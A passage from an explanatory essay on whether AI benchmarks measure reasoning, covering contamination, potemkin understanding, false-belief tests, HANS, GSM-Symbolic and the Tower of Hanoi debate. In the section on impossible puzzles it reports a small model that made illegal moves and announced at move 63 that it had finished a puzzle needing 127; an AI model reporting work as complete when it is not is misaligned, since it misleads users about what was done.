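| GPT-4o (at launch) | 2.7% |
| o1 (at launch) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (leader in January 2026) | 38.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, no tools (April 2026) | 56.8% |
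| Claude Mythos Preview, with tools (April 2026) | 64.7% |

By the middle of 2026, Mythos Preview led Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* with 64.7%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 64.5%. In tests without tools by the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5 led with 55.5%, according to its page on *Humanity's Last Exam*. That score partly reflects an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Fable 5 sends it some safety-flagged questions. In Artificial Analysis's tests, this happened mostly on science questions, including some from this exam.

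The designers also asked each model to rate its confidence in its answers. When a well-calibrated model reports 50% confidence, it is right about half the time. GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89%, meaning it was nearly always wrong but nearly always reported high confidence. GPT-5's error was lower but still large, at 50%. The accuracy score alone doesn't show this overconfidence.

The designers wrote that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own or that it was AGI. Branford and Kraft quote the first half of that sentence as an example of how benchmarks fuel myths about human-like machines. They leave out the second half, which is unfair to the designers. Riemer and Peter quote the whole sentence.

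Riemer and Peter go further than the designers. They say the rising scores mean only that models have "gotten better at the kinds of questions the exam contains", because developers optimise for the leaderboard. But the questions come from more than a hundred subjects, and getting better at all of them would be a considerable achievement. Their argument is much stronger if developers raised the scores by exposing models to the questions themselves.

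### Contamination

Researchers can check for contamination in several ways. Benchmark designers can put a canary string, a unique run of random characters, in the question files. Developers can then filter those files out of their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly been trained on them. Researchers can also keep some questions private and compare a model's scores on the private and public sets, or write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. They can also compare a model's scores on questions from before and after the end of its training data, a method that revealed GPT-4's trouble with newer programming problems.

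None of these checks is conclusive. A canary string does nothing if someone copies the questions onto a website without it, and new questions may happen to be harder than the old ones. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, add that outsiders have almost no way to detect contamination in closed models, because the companies don't publish the training data.

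The clearest measurement comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school word problems. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems to match the originals. Several families of models scored up to about eight percentage points lower on the new set, while the leading models did almost equally well on both. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Measuring what Matters* that contamination has likely contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores. That seems right, but a model that scores 95% on the old problems and 87% on the new ones can still do primary-school arithmetic.

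A model that can search the web may also find HLE's answers there. Zoom's leaderboard carries a warning that search engines have indexed copies of the exam. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, the company blocked known sources of the questions, had another model check every transcript for signs of a leaked answer, and marked confirmed cases wrong. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools, so it could not have searched for those answers, but it may still have been trained on the public questions. Comparing its scores on the public and private sets would be the best evidence of whether it was.

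Developers can also raise a score without training on any test questions. Branford and Kraft describe a suspicion that some developers choose training examples that closely resemble the tasks in SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark. They also quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that Meta used different models for different benchmarks. They object that OpenAI secretly funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and gave only a verbal promise not to train on it. This arrangement gave OpenAI an opportunity to cheat, which is a good reason for distrust but doesn't show that it did.

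Contamination therefore accounts for part of many scores and probably most of a few. It can't fully explain what these systems do, because the best of them have also solved open problems in mathematics, which had no known answers that could have leaked.

### Potemkin understanding

An exam might mislead even if models had never seen any of its questions. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that benchmark scores are an unreliable guide to general cognitive ability, partly because LLMs often fail to learn representations that would let them generalise. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tries to specify what must be true for a short exam to be valid, and why that might hold for people but not for models.

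"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" starts with a concept, such as the haiku, and the set X of all texts relevant to it. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels every text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Nobody can check a student's interpretation on every possible text, but people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S also agrees with it on all of X.

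Suppose, to simplify, that people have only three ideas of what a haiku is: three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, three lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any short poem about nature. Asking for the syllable pattern is then a keystone, because that single question is enough to find out who has the right idea. Nobody with either wrong idea will answer "5-7-5".

A model might answer "5-7-5" and then accept a poem of 5, 8 and 5 syllables as a haiku. No person in this example makes that mistake, so the exam has no question to detect it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built. They write that a keystone is a valid test for LLMs if the set of interpretations LLMs can have is the same as the set people can have. It would be enough for every interpretation an LLM can have to be one that people can have too, because the keystone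 would still detect the mistakes of a model that made only some of the human ones.

To measure how often models fail in this way, they tested seven LLMs on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The keystone was the definition of each concept, which the models gave correctly 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to say whether something was an example of a concept it had defined, produce its own example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't qualify. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

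The paper reports an overall "potemkin rate" of 0.55 for classification and 0.40 each for generation and editing. Random guessing would get half the classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on that task to make 1 mean "no better than chance". The models misclassified about 28% of the examples. The researchers did not double the other two rates, so the models failed 40% of the time when generating and editing. The rates varied a good deal between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the generation tasks and Qwen2-VL failed 62%.

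*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, halves all three rates, which makes the models look better than they were. Its main objection, that students often memorise a definition for an exam without being able to apply it, is still a good one. If so, F_h includes people who define a concept correctly and then misuse it, and a definition was never a keystone. The mathematics would still hold, but the experiment would no longer show that models fail in ways that people don't.

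Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. In a further analysis they required correct answers to several classification questions as well as a correct definition, and found that this only modestly improved how models did on ten further questions. But someone who gets each question right 90% of the time, independently, will get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The paper also has no comparison group of people who took the same tests. The researchers say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the mistakes they list. That is easy to believe about the rhyme, but harder to believe about the bias questions, which used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, with behavioural scientists supplying the right answers. I doubt that most people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would agree with the experts on all of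 those.

The paper's second experiment needed no answer key. A model produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged in a separate conversation whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so about 2% of the time, compared with 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. This suggests that some of the contradictions came from answering without reasoning first.

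The third experiment looks worse for the reasoning models. Each model answered a question from MMLU, wrote related questions, answered those correctly or with a deliberate error, and then marked its own answers. The marks were wrong in about 31% of cases overall and in 33% for o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model that understood the concept would have marked correctly. In one of their examples, Claude correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not agree with that answer when marking it. Many people who know what a third cousin is would get confused by the same question, so such a disagreement may reflect a slip in working through the family tree rather than a faulty concept.

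The newest models in these experiments date from early 2025. Reasoning models contradicted themselves far less than ordinary models did, which gives some reason to expect better results from later models, but the third experiment gives much less reason to expect them.

### False-belief tests

Psychologists have a standard test of whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken. In the test, John puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and Mary moves it to a basket while he is away. The child is then asked where John will look for the book. A child who answers "in the basket" has ignored the fact that John doesn't know the book was moved. Most children start to answer correctly at around four, and psychologists treat success as a sign of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and know.

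Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave stories of this kind to LLMs. In early 2023 he reported that a November 2022 version of GPT-3 had solved 93% of his tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds do. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in LLMs.

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, responded within weeks by making small changes to the stories. In one of Kosinski's tasks, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. Ullman changed the bag to transparent plastic so that Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still predicted that she would believe the bag was full of chocolate. Ullman argued that failures like this should count for more than a high average score, because a model that had learned the usual pattern of these stories could pass the standard versions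 without reasoning about what Sam believes.

Kosinski's published version, in 2024, had much stricter scoring. Each of the 40 tasks included a false-belief story, three control stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. The same GPT-3 model that had solved 93% of the earlier tasks now solved 20%. GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of a six-year-old. So Ullman had been right about the older model, whose ability the first test had greatly overstated. But GPT-4's result is hard to explain by a tendency to always choose the label, because a system that did so would fail the controls.

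Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. They used 192 passages that varied in whether the character had seen the object move, whether the last sentence was about what he thinks or where he looks, and which location was mentioned first. They measured the probability each model gave to the two possible last words, instead of asking it a question, and calculated the log odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For example, if a model gives "box" a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, the log odds are ln(0.6 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.1. The positive number means that the model gave a higher probability to the box, where John left the book.

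In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds shifted reliably in the right direction with what the character knew. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. The largest models in the main sample had only 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so these results don't show how the leading models would do.

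The researchers also found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the passage ended with what he "thinks" than with where he "looks", so even people's scores on this test partly reflect its wording. This effect was about as large in people as in a typical model, so the statistics of language could in principle explain it. Those statistics couldn't explain the much larger effect of what John had seen, because people responded to that far more strongly than any model did.

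### Human error on the same tests

Those 613 adults gave the wrong answer about one time in six on a task designed for small children. Nobody concludes from this that adults lack theory of mind, because they were skimming or misread a sentence. People also fail on odd variants of familiar questions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say two, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists reported this in 1981, and their change to the question was about as small as Ullman's change to the bag, which he made transparent.

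This is a good reply to anyone who thinks one silly mistake proves a model understands nothing. It also applies to one part of the potemkin argument. After GPT-4o had written its faulty poem, it recognised that the words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues think no human would give that combination of answers. But a person who had to compose a poem aloud, with no chance to revise it, might well produce a bad rhyme and admit it a moment later. We would say that they knew what a rhyme was but had performed badly.

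The reply does much less to justify treating a model's pass like a person's. We trust tests on people despite their errors because we know roughly what those errors are like. Someone who falls for the Moses question will correct the mistake when you repeat the name slowly, and we don't doubt that they can read. For models, researchers have to find out which failures are slips and which reflect a missing ability, for instance by repeating the question, pointing at the overlooked detail or allowing time to reason. If a model recovers as easily as a person does, the failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

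Tests for people also leave out checks that people don't need. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score therefore wouldn't predict how it does on the same problems with larger numbers, where LLMs struggle. Human exams also rarely repeat a question in different wordings, although LLMs can be sensitive to small changes in a prompt.

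### What validation would involve

To find out how often benchmark developers deal with such problems, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them down with keywords and an LLM, and had 29 experts review the remaining 445 benchmarks. About 22% of the papers didn't define what they were measuring. Among those that did, 47.8% used a contested definition, so roughly 59% of all benchmarks had either a contested definition or none. Only 53.4% came with any evidence or argument for construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten consisted of complete real-world tasks.

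The review left out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference, and two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately well. A test can also be valid even if its paper doesn't argue that it is. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K to be generally valid as a measure of primary-school mathematics, but saw a problem when people took the result as a measure of "logical reasoning".

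Philosophers of psychology disagree about what it takes to show that a test is valid. Timo Freiesleben of LMU Munich compares three accounts in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defends, a test is valid only if the construct it is meant to measure exists and differences in that construct cause the differences in scores. The bar exam would be a valid test of legal reasoning in GPT-4 only if legal reasoning existed inside GPT-4 and produced its score. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for current science. Researchers who look inside LLMs have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as doing addition or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for anything as broad as reasoning.

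Under the inferential account, developed by Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, researchers validate a particular interpretation or use of a test score. A model's bar exam score might then be good evidence that it can answer a client's routine questions but poor evidence that it can run a trial. This fits Riemer and Peter's advice to try a model on the work you need done. Freiesleben objects that the account explains too little about what reasoning is to settle whether a test has measured it.

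He prefers the nomological account, on which a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observable results. To measure reasoning, he would start from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted model of human abilities with narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would first validate tests of the narrow tasks, then check whether the scores fit the expected pattern. They can already do part of this by checking whether a benchmark correlates with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and much less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines both kinds of validity in 56 benchmarks.

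Borsboom objects that few psychological terms have a network precise enough to define them. Freiesleben answers that richer networks are feasible for LLMs, which can take hundreds of tests without getting tired. He admits that a theory of human abilities may not fit machines, but would start with one anyway, because people will understand the word "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend. But if reasoning and working memory were correlated in people and unrelated in LLMs, researchers could conclude either that the reasoning test is invalid for LLMs or that LLMs reason differently from people. They couldn't determine which from the network alone.

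## Changing the questions to see whether the score survives

Correlations between tests reveal little about how a system arrived at a particular answer. Researchers can learn more by changing the questions so that a suspected shortcut no longer works but the ability they care about still does, and then checking whether the score changes.

The method is more than a century old. Its most famous subject was Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s whose story Mitchell told on Quanta Magazine's podcast. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. If someone asked for 14 plus 12, he would tap 26 times, and many scientists believed that he could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people question Hans from where he couldn't see them, and Hans failed. He also failed if the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been reading a small, unconscious signal in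 people's faces when his taps reached the right number.

Neither change made the arithmetic any harder, so a horse that could add would have done as well as before. Ullman's transparent popcorn bag was the same kind of test. Researchers can also take away something that the ability needs. Mitchell described an AI system that was good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still answer them when researchers withheld the diagrams, so something in the wording of the questions must have given the answers away.

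### Sentences that defeat a shortcut

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) applied the method to language models. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A system could get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by checking that every word of the second sentence appears in the first.

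To tell these explanations apart, the researchers swapped the two people in the first sentence. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words, but it doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge. A system that relies on the shortcut will say it does.

They had good reason to suspect that systems were using the shortcut. MNLI, a popular collection of sentence pairs for training and testing such systems, has 2,158 training examples where the shortcut gives the right answer and only 261 where it gives the wrong one. A system that used the shortcut on those examples would be right 89% of the time.

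Their new test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), contained 30,000 pairs, and the shortcuts gave the wrong answer for half of them. BERT, a Google model among the best of its day, scored 84% on the standard MNLI test. On HANS it was right at least 95% of the time when the shortcut worked. When the shortcut failed, it scored between 4% and 16%, depending on the type of sentence, and on pairs like the one about the actor and the judge it scored 0%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, and a model that was only confused by the new sentences might have done about the same. A score near zero means that BERT was giving the shortcut's answer almost every time.

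People also found HANS harder than MNLI. A group of 95 online workers scored 76%, and three linguists scored 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%), so the shortcut doesn't explain their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT with 30,000 extra examples of the same kinds, about 8% of the original training set's size, and its score on HANS rose to nearly 100%. It is hard to say whether BERT had acquired the ability or only a better set of shortcuts. When the researchers left certain kinds of sentence out of the extra training, BERT still handled some of them well but failed completely on others. It scored 0% on passive sentences where the right answer was "yes", probably because all the passive sentences in its extra training had the answer "no".

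### School arithmetic with altered details

The problem about Oliver and his kiwis comes from a similar test for newer models. In the original version, five of the kiwis that Oliver picks on Sunday are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is still 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from the benchmark GSM8K into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 problems, keeping the numbers close to the original range so that the arithmetic would be about as easy. They also made longer versions of the problems. For example, one problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs less per minute after the first 10 minutes, and its longest version adds a further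 price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10. Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer, like the one about the small kiwis.

These are the scores, in per cent, of six of the 25 models:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
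| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that LLMs probably match patterns from their training data rather than reason formally. The three kinds of change support this conclusion to very different degrees.

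New names and numbers made little difference to the best models' scores. Most of the 25 models did slightly worse on the new problems, which could be a sign of contamination, but Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued in a 2025 reply that most of the drops were not statistically significant. With only 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy was 92.7% would still score 96 or more about one time in seven by luck, so o1-preview's higher score on the originals could be chance. All the models also answered the same 100 original problems, so if those had slightly easier numbers, most models would score lower on the new ones.

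Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They say that a true reasoner who can solve a problem about one child will always solve it when the child has a different name, so its answers shouldn't be treated like tosses of a weighted coin. Gemma 2 9B was not consistent in this way. The researchers admit that people aren't perfectly consistent either, but believe that the inconsistency is extremely small on problems this easy. They didn't test this on people, and it needs testing, because the adults given a children's false-belief task got it wrong one time in six.

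The longer problems caused much bigger drops in the small models' scores. But these problems are harder, so the result doesn't isolate a shortcut the way HANS did. A child who has just learned to solve two-step problems will also do worse on four-step ones. And the score of o1-preview, a reasoning model, hardly dropped.

The paper's strongest evidence comes from adding an irrelevant clause to the problems. The clause adds no step to the solution, yet it lowered even o1-preview's score by about 15 points. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the irrelevant clause is that prices were 10% lower last year. The right total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

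One objection is that school problems rarely include useless information, so it was reasonable for the models to treat the clause as relevant. Children make the same assumption. When researchers in Grenoble told pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age, most pupils combined the numbers to get an answer. They could add, but they had learned to use every number in a school problem.

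Mirzadeh and colleagues partly tested this objection. They showed two small models eight solved problems, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. Llama 3 8B did no better afterwards, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. A person would probably have learned from the examples to ignore such clauses. So for the small models, at least, a misunderstanding about what kind of question to expect doesn't fully explain the failure.

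### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 another Apple team, which included several of the same researchers, published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper about reasoning models. The team used puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time without changing the rules. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole solution wrong.

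The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of discs with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps the positions of red and blue pieces in a row by sliding and jumping them. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks.

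The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same companies, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and ran each puzzle 25 times per model. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote much less text. Claude's thinking mode often found a correct solution early and then kept trying wrong ones. The reasoning models did clearly better on medium-difficulty puzzles. On the hardest ones, both kinds of model scored zero.

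Claude's thinking mode solved almost every puzzle with five discs, but by nine discs most of the reasoning models solved almost none. The models wrote longer reasoning for harder puzzles until they neared the point where their accuracy collapsed. Their reasoning then became shorter, although they had room to write much more.

Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution procedure in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Performance still collapsed at about the same number of discs. They concluded that reasoning models have trouble with exact computation and may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

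### The output limit and the impossible puzzles

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen, who credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the models had reached their output limit or had stopped because the answer was getting too long.

To move n discs, the player must first move the n − 1 smaller discs out of the way, then move the largest, and then put the smaller discs back on top. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, and M(1) = 1. This gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution. An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Lawsen found that one move takes about ten tokens. Claude and DeepSeek's models could write at most 64,000 tokens.

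| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No model with a limit of 64,000 tokens could write out the solution for 15 discs, however well it understood the puzzle. Lawsen was right about this, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs from their revised paper.

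But the limit can't explain a collapse at eight discs, where the list of moves takes up only 4% of the allowance. Lawsen first assumed that models write out the full list again at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven discs and explained the collapse almost perfectly. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues instead that models stop early by choice. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued, "but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

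Some models evidently do stop early, but in most of Apple's experiments, Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves rather than the short list of correct moves that stopping early would leave. With eight discs, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. On move 23 of a seven-disc puzzle, it put disc 5 on top of disc 3. It then made more illegal moves and announced at move 63 that it had finished, although the puzzle takes at least 127.

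Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together struggled with as few as four. The copies mostly made legal moves, but went back and forth without finishing.

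These results rule out the output limit as the main cause. They don't show that the models failed to understand the puzzle, because a small, steady rate of error would produce a similar collapse. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete five discs without a mistake 73% of the time (0.99³¹), seven discs 28% of the time and eight discs only 8% of the time, and it will almost never complete ten. Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't change this, since one mistake at any stage still ruins the solution.

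Shojaee and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation too. An LLM normally picks each token partly at random, so they ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness switched off. It still collapsed at eight discs, and did slightly worse. This shows that random choice wasn't the cause, though a model can make slips without it. Better evidence is that Claude sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. If its error rate per move were constant, the number of discs shouldn't matter so early on.

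Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This shows that the models could state the procedure correctly. It is weaker evidence that they could work it out themselves, because the program appears in many textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues point this out in their reply to critics, and compare the request to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand.

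Lawsen's other main objection, which was correct, was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Apple's team had included such puzzles and scored the models as failing them. The team dropped these puzzles from the revised paper, with the mild explanation that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size. They added that most of the models had already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 crossings.

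That was a reasonable defence for the models they had tested, but it didn't hold for long. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with the two-person boat, the size Apple had used for three pairs. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs. That task is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where the solutions are short but hard to find.

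The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, every other move takes the smallest disc one peg further round in the same direction, and between those moves there is only one legal way to move a different disc. Someone who knows this never has to plan, but does have to remember where all the discs are. River Crossing requires a search. In Blocks World, Apple's prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any valid one, although the simulator would have accepted either. So the four puzzles measured a mixture of planning, searching and keeping track of the pieces, and a collapse in accuracy on one of them doesn't establish a limit on reasoning in general.

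Whether reasoning includes long, exact bookkeeping is also debatable. A ten-line program can solve the Tower of Hanoi perfectly, but few people would say it reasons. A person who can explain the procedure but loses their place at move 40 still understands the puzzle.

### When a failure is weak evidence

The linguist Noam Chomsky popularized the distinction between competence and performance in the 1960s. People know the grammar of their language but still produce ungrammatical sentences when tired or distracted, so a linguist who counted every slip as ignorance would get the grammar wrong. In a 2020 article, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction, because a machine can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

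Some of Firestone's evidence comes from images that look like static to people but that a computer vision system confidently labels as everyday objects. The system has to choose a label from a fixed list, while a person is free to say that the picture is just noise, so their different answers may not mean that they see the images differently. People did much better than chance when Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou gave them a choice of labels and asked them to guess which one the machine had picked. Firestone recommends putting people and machines under the same constraints before comparing them.

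The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf have extended the argument to LLMs. They say researchers worry a great deal about seeing human qualities in machines and too little about the opposite mistake, which they call anthropocentric bias. One form is concluding that a model lacks an ability because it failed, when an incidental obstacle caused the failure. Another is dismissing a model's successful method because it differs from the human one.

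Research on nested sentences, in which one clause sits inside another, provides an example of an incidental obstacle. LLMs had done worse on these sentences than people, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind put a few examples in the prompt, the larger models did better than the people had.

This argument is strong when the help is as slight as in Lampinen's experiment, but it gets weaker as the help increases, because at some point the help supplies the ability. BERT needed 30,000 extra examples to pass HANS, and it would be odd to say it had been competent all along. Even so, McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that BERT could already tell the subject of a sentence from its object. They think it mainly lacked examples showing that the difference mattered for this task.

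The defence can also become unfalsifiable. Anyone determined to believe that a model can reason can blame each failure on an obstacle such as the wording of the prompt, the length of the answer or the harness. If no failure could count against the claim, successes don't provide much support for it either.

To avoid this, a defender has to name an obstacle that researchers can detect independently of the failure, and predict that the model will succeed once they remove it. Lawsen's argument about output limits met this standard, but its prediction that models would succeed at eight discs, where they had ample room, was wrong. The argument about the river crossings also met the standard, and Gemini's results supported it. The explanation that models chose to stop was less satisfactory, because Lawsen introduced it after the corrected calculation had failed to fit, and most of the recorded mistakes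 were wrong moves.

Critics of LLMs can make the same mistake in reverse by attributing every success to memorised text and every failure to a lack of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that the models did badly at River Crossing because large versions of it are rare on the web. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it. Gemini's success with 100 pairs makes it less likely that familiarity was the whole explanation, unless solutions of that size are common online.

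A fair comparison would also need to test people. Apple's team didn't ask anyone to write out 255 moves without discs to look at, and most people who tried would probably make a mistake somewhere. People could draw the pegs and check their work, which would give them some advantage over the models, but the models also had a great deal of scratch space and left most of it unused.

### Easy questions at the end of 2026

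Models have improved a good deal since these experiments. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday problems on which people without special knowledge used to beat every LLM. The human score was 83.7%, from only nine people. The team used to say on its website that this was higher than any tested model's score, including Claude Fable's 81.9%, but it has now crossed out that sentence and the words "Still Surpasses" in its slogan about human reasoning.

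In November 2026 Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether the best models can do easy things reliably. The researchers started with questions that are easy to explain, straightforward to solve and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

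The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants of the same question. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

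Most of the drop from about 97% to 86% is what one would expect from the stricter scoring, so it is weak evidence that the models depend on the exact wording of a question. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The observed average is only slightly lower. The result mainly shows that the models still make occasional, scattered mistakes on easy questions. A model that had memorised one version of each question would do much worse on the variants. The weaker models scored far lower on the stricter measure, and one was consistently right in only 18.6% of cases.

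The stricter score is often the better guide for someone who wants to use a model, because a system that reads meters all day, for example, has to be right every time. It is harder to interpret as evidence about intelligence, because it doesn't separate occasional mistakes from a lack of ability.

Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Extra reasoning time improved those answers far less than it improved answers to questions about text and symbols. A model that miscounts the mugs may be able to count but unable to make out the steam. Researchers could check this by describing each picture in words and asking the same question again. If the errors disappeared, the fault would lie in the model's vision rather than its reasoning.

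The results also bear on Apple's suggestion that reasoning models had hit a fundamental barrier. Kelly and colleagues note that AI has helped produce formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem. That is hard to reconcile with a general inability to reason through many steps. It doesn't show that the same systems could recite 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, because a proof checker can catch an error and let the system correct it.

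## ARC-AGI: puzzles meant to measure learning, not knowledge

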